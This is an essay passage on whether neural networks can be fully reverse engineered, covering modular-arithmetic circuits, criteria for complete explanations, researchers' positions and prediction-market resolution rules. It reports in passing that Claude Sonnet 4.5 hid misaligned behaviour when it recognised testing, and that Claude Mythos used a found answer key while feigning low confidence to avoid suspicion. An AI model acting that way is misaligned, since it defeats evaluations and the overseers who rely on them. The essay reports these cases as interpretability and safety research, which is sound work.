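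Idealising a network can also hide what it does. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports networks whose input weights look more like square waves, which jump between two values, than like smooth cosines. Some were trained on so many wrong labels that they were right only 0.40% of the time. The researchers used the offsets in those networks to build idealised models, which were right 95.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the networks contained much of the algorithm, but the idealised models would nearly always be wrong about what the networks output.

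These accounts also differ in how much they try to explain. He and colleagues describe how training selects a frequency for each neuron: all the frequencies grow, and one that starts out larger and better aligned comes to dominate. The task doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses, since *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a network trained modulo 31 that spreads its reliance over more frequencies than a reference network does. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work hadn't fully answered why training produces waves at all. A person can know what a finished network computes without knowing why training produced waves or how it selected their frequencies.

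### From addition to group multiplication

*The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 multiply by adding exponents on a circle. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so we can replace 1 with the exponent 0, 2 with 1, 4 with 2, and 3 with 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, subtract 4 because the powers repeat after four steps, and get 1, the exponent of 2. When the numbers are relabelled in this way, the networks' weights contain only a few frequencies. Multiplication at first seemed to need a messier algorithm than addition because, with the original labels, the weights contained nearly every frequency.

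Researchers have found it harder to agree on how networks combine shuffles. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, in which multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) extended the rotation algorithm to such groups. In its account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, just as networks combine rotations in modular addition.

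*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, studied a one-layer network on the shuffles of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. The network sorts the shuffles into sets called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the shuffles that move the first object to second place. If one of these is followed by a shuffle that moves whatever is in second place to third, the first object must end up third, regardless of where the others go. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle without matrix multiplication.

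Stander and colleagues had also noticed early on that activations were concentrated on the mathematical components that the matrix account uses. They called the observations "incontrovertible" but said the reason for them was unclear, and advised treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly. McCracken and colleagues take their result to refute the claim that the matrix account is universal, and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they didn't test groups between the two extremes of modular addition and shuffles. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* found both earlier accounts partly right, which suggests that the choice isn't simply between matrices and cosets.

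### The five demands applied

The claim that these networks have been fully reverse engineered meets the criteria for readability and outputs, but not for documentation or performance. The internal steps are still in dispute.

| Network | Readable program | Every part documented | Same answers | Same internal steps | Performance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, modulo 113 | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Accuracy but not loss |
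| Yip and colleagues, modulo 59 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | To within 3–5% | Only loose limits on error |
| He and colleagues, modulo 23 | Yes | Nearly | Yes | If idealised | If idealised |

The program is a few lines long. For each candidate answer, it adds up the cosines at the key frequencies, then chooses the candidate with the highest total. A reader can run it with a calculator and explain what each step is for and why the program works.

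The networks are almost always right, so comparing their answers can't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The scores a network assigns to the possible answers are more informative. In Nanda and colleagues' network, five cosines account for 95% of the variation in these scores.

Documentation is least complete in that same network, where 79 of the 512 neurons don't fit a single-frequency formula well. The record from He and colleagues is the closest to complete, since each of their neurons reduces to a frequency, two sizes and two offsets. McCracken and colleagues set a higher standard. They believe the field can't claim a full understanding of the task until it knows how many neurons a network needs for each frequency, which they haven't been able to determine.

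Researchers disagree about the internal steps. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues hold that attention helps to multiply the inputs in ordinary transformers, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hold that these networks use essentially the same method as Pizza. Neither side's account matches the network's intermediate values exactly. This matters less to someone who only wants the general method, because both sides agree that the network uses circles and several frequencies.

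Performance is the hardest requirement to meet. Calculating the loss of Nanda and colleagues' network from the five cosines gives a figure five times too low. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the loss approaches zero as the weights grow, but only for the idealised network. ARC's definition of full understanding can't yet be applied to any of the three accounts, because none lists, in bits, the facts about the weights that it depends on. Zhong and colleagues didn't offer a program for the networks without circles, so there was nothing to test. The original claim of full reverse engineering never covered these networks, though the common accounts from 2025 may cover many of them.

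## Human limits, language models and who decides

Researchers still disagree about the internal steps of small networks that only do modular addition. Whether anyone could fully interpret a language model is much more contentious, partly because people define success very differently.

### What one person could know

A commenter under Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considered three possible versions of the goal. In the first, full understanding means that one particular person can answer any question about the model without passing the question to another system. The commenter thought this unattainable because the world is very detailed, a model absorbs a lot of that detail, and no person can hold it all.

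The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers. If each neuron had a correct 15-word description, someone could read them all in about 300 hours. But a neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer, which makes about 46 billion pairs, and spending one second on each would take nearly 1,500 years. Most of the pairs probably don't matter, but someone would have to confirm that before ignoring them.

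Perhaps the person only has to answer one question at a time and can look up details as needed. The commenter replied that a perfect answer still depends on the whole model. Suppose we ask whether a model ever reveals a password that its owner told it to keep secret. Finding the circuit that makes it refuse isn't enough, because an unusual phrase could trigger another part of the model that overrides that circuit. We would have to rule out such overrides everywhere in the model.

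That leaves answers with good but inconclusive support. The commenter used to be more optimistic about these, but now thinks they are hard to get in practice too, because of self-repair and the attention heads that push against the correct answer. The commenter also asked why the work should be called "ambitious" instead of "pragmatic" if researchers settle for this much uncertainty.

The limits of human memory rule out less than they seem to, because an explanation can be complete even if nobody has all of it in mind. No programmer remembers every line of a large operating system, but the source code is all there and different people can check different parts. Hidden structure is a more serious problem because it rules out certainty without a proof, and proofs have so far worked only for very small networks. Most of the criteria don't require certainty, since they allow some error rate on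 a named set of inputs. But an explanation that is wrong on one input in a million could miss the behaviour people fear if that behaviour is equally rare.

### Progress without a finish line

Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but thinks researchers can measure progress without a final definition because current methods are so far from passing the strictest tests. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in each test and replace it with a stricter one. With good enough tests, they could build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1 (2018), and studying it would teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

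Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that scored better on measures such as loss recovered. But the researchers didn't know how to interpret a lower but nonzero error, or how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. Their prediction that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs mostly turned out to be false.

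The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", practical tests tied to a safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the activation pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

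This useful result required only a very incomplete understanding of the model, so success on a proxy task can't show that an explanation is complete. Gao's tests can at least rank explanations by how much they leave out, but DeepMind's experience suggests that a better score may bring no practical benefit for a long time. The two groups measure different things, and only Gao's tests are relevant to a claim of full interpretation.

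Nanda's doubts are largely about time. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead" because competition will push companies to deploy human-level AI before anyone can understand it deeply and reliably. The DeepMind post is a little more cautious, calling near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach" but not ruling out that it would work with enough time and investment.

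Nanda hopes instead for fairly reliable methods that developers can combine with other safeguards. The interview's summary suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help. How much it would help depends on which concepts the method can't detect. If a method can detect the concept of deceiving the user but randomly misses it one time in ten, a model that uses the concept three times has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected. The model will always go undetected if the method can't detect that concept at all. Nanda said in the interview that people shouldn't expect complete confidence from any field of safety research, and Wiblin asked whether this was because deception could be hidden in the part of a model that nobody understands.

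### Whether a readable explanation exists

More time and effort won't help people interpret a network that contains nothing they could understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises must contain something to explain. The natural world follows regular patterns, which also appear in training data. A network can do well on new inputs only by learning some of these patterns, and learning them gives it internal structure. They define structure as whatever makes a system's behaviour compressible. A network that has memorised random labels has no such structure.

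A compressed description doesn't have to be readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. To get from "compressible" to "readable", they also need to assume the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They present it as a conjecture and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

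Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only part of a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. A language model has also learned an enormous number of facts that follow no rule, so a complete account of the model would probably combine readable algorithms with very long tables. A follow-up paper by Ayonrinde proposes teaching people the concepts that machines use, which suggests that what counts as readable could change.

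Sceptics doubt that the readable part would be worth much. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that nobody is likely to distil a model's behaviour into a paragraph, or about a kilobyte of text, and that if they could, the model could probably have been much smaller. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". It also argues that a compressed explanation loses edge cases, which matter for performance and safety.

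This is a good argument against short explanations, but none of the criteria limits an explanation to one paragraph. A kilobyte holds only 256 weights at 32 bits each, so it couldn't even list the weights of ARC's 432-parameter network. The point about edge cases also applies to longer explanations, and it is consistent with results on the recipient task, where published circuits reproduced most of GPT-2 small's correct answers but few of its mistakes.

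*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a related worry, that faithful explanations of larger systems must become too complex to use. It argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. Researchers can observe and change anything inside a network, which biologists can't do with a cell. However, people designed only the training procedure, not the method the network learned. Biologists also don't claim to understand any organism completely, so the comparison supports continuing the research more than it supports expecting a complete interpretation.

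### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is more confident than any of them that explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC*, he claims that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table when we expected them to spread out evenly, or a search method works 99% of the time when we expected 1%. Christiano writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough that their calculations roughly match the results. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle".

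Language models are the clear exception. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 a batch of random maths problems and see that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. Christiano thinks the model differs from the billiard balls only in being far more complex, and that an explanation very likely exists.

Christiano is less sure that anyone can find such an explanation. ARC is betting that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, found the behaviours of language models, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

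The history of mathematics is weaker evidence here than it looks, because mathematicians mostly study phenomena they can state in a few lines and have had decades or centuries to explain the hard ones. Their problems also weren't produced by adjusting trillions of parameters until something worked, as large neural networks are. ARC's own record isn't encouraging so far, since it has yet to explain a trained network with 432 parameters.

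The explanations might also be unreadable, as ARC has said elsewhere. Christiano could therefore be right about all of this even if the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is false. The table shows what each side would accept.

| | Is it attainable? | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| The commenter | No | One person can answer any question about the model |
| Gao | Possibly | Explanations that pass ever stricter tests without any loss of performance |
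| Nanda | Probably not in time | Fairly reliable detection of what a model is thinking, and success on practical tasks |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Only if their conjecture is true | A readable explanation whose steps closely match the network's activations |
| Christiano | About a 10% chance before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete | Automatically found explanations that predict behaviour, even where sampling can't |

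Christiano's version is the most testable of these. If ARC fails, he expects a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Gao's version has no final test, so it can't fail in the same way, but nobody could use it to declare the work finished.

### Explanations that only machines can use

AI systems can already report on a model's activations in plain English. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) describes "activation verbalizers", models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos accidentally found an answer key. The verbalizer's report suggested that Mythos chose to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious".

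A report like this can be very useful, but it explains little about how the model works. The verbalizer is itself a network that nobody understands, and it tends to guess when it lacks the information. It usually works best as a copy of the model it examines, which is awkward for anyone testing whether that model is deceptive. A related method, the natural language autoencoder, checks the text by turning it back into activations. If these are close to the original activations, the text must contain most of the information, although people could still misread it.

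*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to help people understand models. Some of the information would pass through a form that people can inspect, such as a short list of features. The assistant would answer people's questions, and they could often check its answers by experiment. This avoids the limits of human memory, because the assistant stores the detail and a person needs only the part relevant to their question. Hidden structure would remain a problem, since the assistant might not detect it either.

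ARC's kind of explanation could fully account for a model's performance and still be useless to a human reader. Anyone who calls a model "interpreted" therefore needs to say whether a person or a machine has to understand it.

### Rules written for prediction markets

People who want to bet on full interpretation need a rule for deciding when it has happened. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* has an unusually detailed one. (Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events.) The question resolves as "yes" when researchers widely agree that they fully understand GPT-2's internal operations across a broad range of tasks. The rules list three signs of agreement:

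- papers at leading conferences that explicitly declare the problem solved
- widespread agreement in recognised forums and announcements from major laboratories
- benchmark studies that demonstrate complete understanding and the ability to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour

The consensus has to be "broad and sustained", so a single paper isn't enough.

A commenter pointed out that the question's title doesn't match its rules. The title is about what percentage of the problem researchers have solved, but under the rules the question resolves "yes" only if they solve all of it and otherwise stays open indefinitely. Traders have put it at 33%. Under the rules, that is supposed to be the chance that researchers will eventually agree that they understand all of GPT-2, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a third of GPT-2 is understood.

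The rules also contradict themselves. Their introduction says researchers must "sufficiently" understand the majority of GPT-2's computations, while the criteria say they must fully understand all of them. The rules also refer to the standard GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019, but OpenAI released four sizes that year, the largest with about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest.

A rule based on counting avoids disputes over what experts think, but it can count the wrong thing. Manifold's market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) used a list of research questions by Nanda. It counted a problem if the list showed any existing work on it, even if no one had solved it. The market resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems, up from 12 when it opened.

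Another approach is to appoint a judge. A Manifold question about transparency into language models by the end of 2026 depends on the verdict of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. One trader asked him for an example of a behaviour whose explanation would be enough. A single judge can always reach a decision, but traders have to predict the judge's standards as well as the research.

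A more practical test is whether someone can erase and rewrite large parts of a model while maintaining its performance. The test comes from a Manifold question about how much money any one company will earn from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, where it is called a high bar. It would be an excellent test if people had to write the new parts from the explanation alone. Without that condition, they could train a replacement that works just as well and learn nothing about the original.

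### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for how closely an explanation must match a language model, and no single number would suit every model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* compares GPT-2 with GPT-4. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its outputs a lot, while doing the same to GPT-4 might change its outputs much less, because the remaining 5% could still handle many of the most common predictions. The same KL divergence threshold might therefore require a nearly complete explanation of GPT-2 but allow one that omits most of GPT-4. Converting the loss into training compute partly corrects for this, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

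The set of inputs is also unclear. "A broad range of tasks" could mean ordinary web text, a list of benchmarks, or anything that fits into GPT-2's input, including nonsense. A good match on familiar text isn't enough for Christiano's purpose. He wants an explanation of a model's training behavior to predict what the model will do elsewhere, for example whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

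For newer systems, the rules would also have to define what researchers are interpreting. Martian, an interpretability company offering a $1 million prize for work on such problems, points out that many methods assume a model does all its computation in a single pass through its layers. A reasoning model works over many passes and may use outside tools. Someone could explain every pass and still not know how the whole system reaches its answers.

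Expert consensus has an advantage over a fixed test, because experts can reject an explanation that passes the test for the wrong reasons. But experts can also agree too early. *The Discrete-Log Clock* still described the modular addition network as fully reverse-engineered in 2026, well after other groups had challenged parts of the account. Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was widespread in 2023, but Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams then got different results from the same model, and that features turned out to be much vaguer than they had seemed. Requiring agreement to last helps only if critics keep testing the explanation.

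It also matters who decides. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports a prediction by Eric Ho, the founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers will "fully decode neural nets by 2028". Ho may be right, but his role gives him an interest in the answer. The problem is worse for the most capable models, since outsiders can't examine the weights unless the developer lets them. A declaration from the developer alone would be weak evidence. It would be much stronger if independent researchers chose the tests after the developer had published its explanation.

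The GPT-2 rules don't mention help from AI. A separate market, on fully understanding a model by 2028, came up in a discussion of ambitious interpretability. Its creator said that a solution would count even if AI assistants had done much of the work, but not if a hostile AI took over and then solved the problem for itself. Alex Gibson doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028. But Gibson objected to judging the research by that deadline, because rigorous work on small systems can test the assumptions behind methods such as sparse autoencoders.

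Letting AI systems search for an explanation seems harmless if people can check the result, but relying on a model to vouch for itself is much riskier. A Manifold poll on whether users in 2028 will be able to learn why an AI system made a particular choice defines "true reasons" as the AI's correct account of its own decision-making, in terms people can understand. One respondent objected that users wouldn't know the true reasons unless they could verify that account. People should be able to verify any AI-written explanation, whichever system writes it.

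Finally, a rule has to specify whether a model trained to be interpretable would count. The GPT-2 question excludes all modified versions, so even if Gao's programme produced a fully understood model as capable as GPT-2, the question would stay open. Gao admits that building new models makes it harder to compare results with earlier work, but guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. One idea is to train a sparse model whose activations can be translated to and from those of an ordinary model on a narrow set of inputs.

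Excluding the new model makes sense if the question is about GPT-2, because two models with the same abilities can work in different ways. But if the question is whether people can understand any model that writes as well as GPT-2, a purpose-built one should count. Either rule can work if it names the exact weights in advance.
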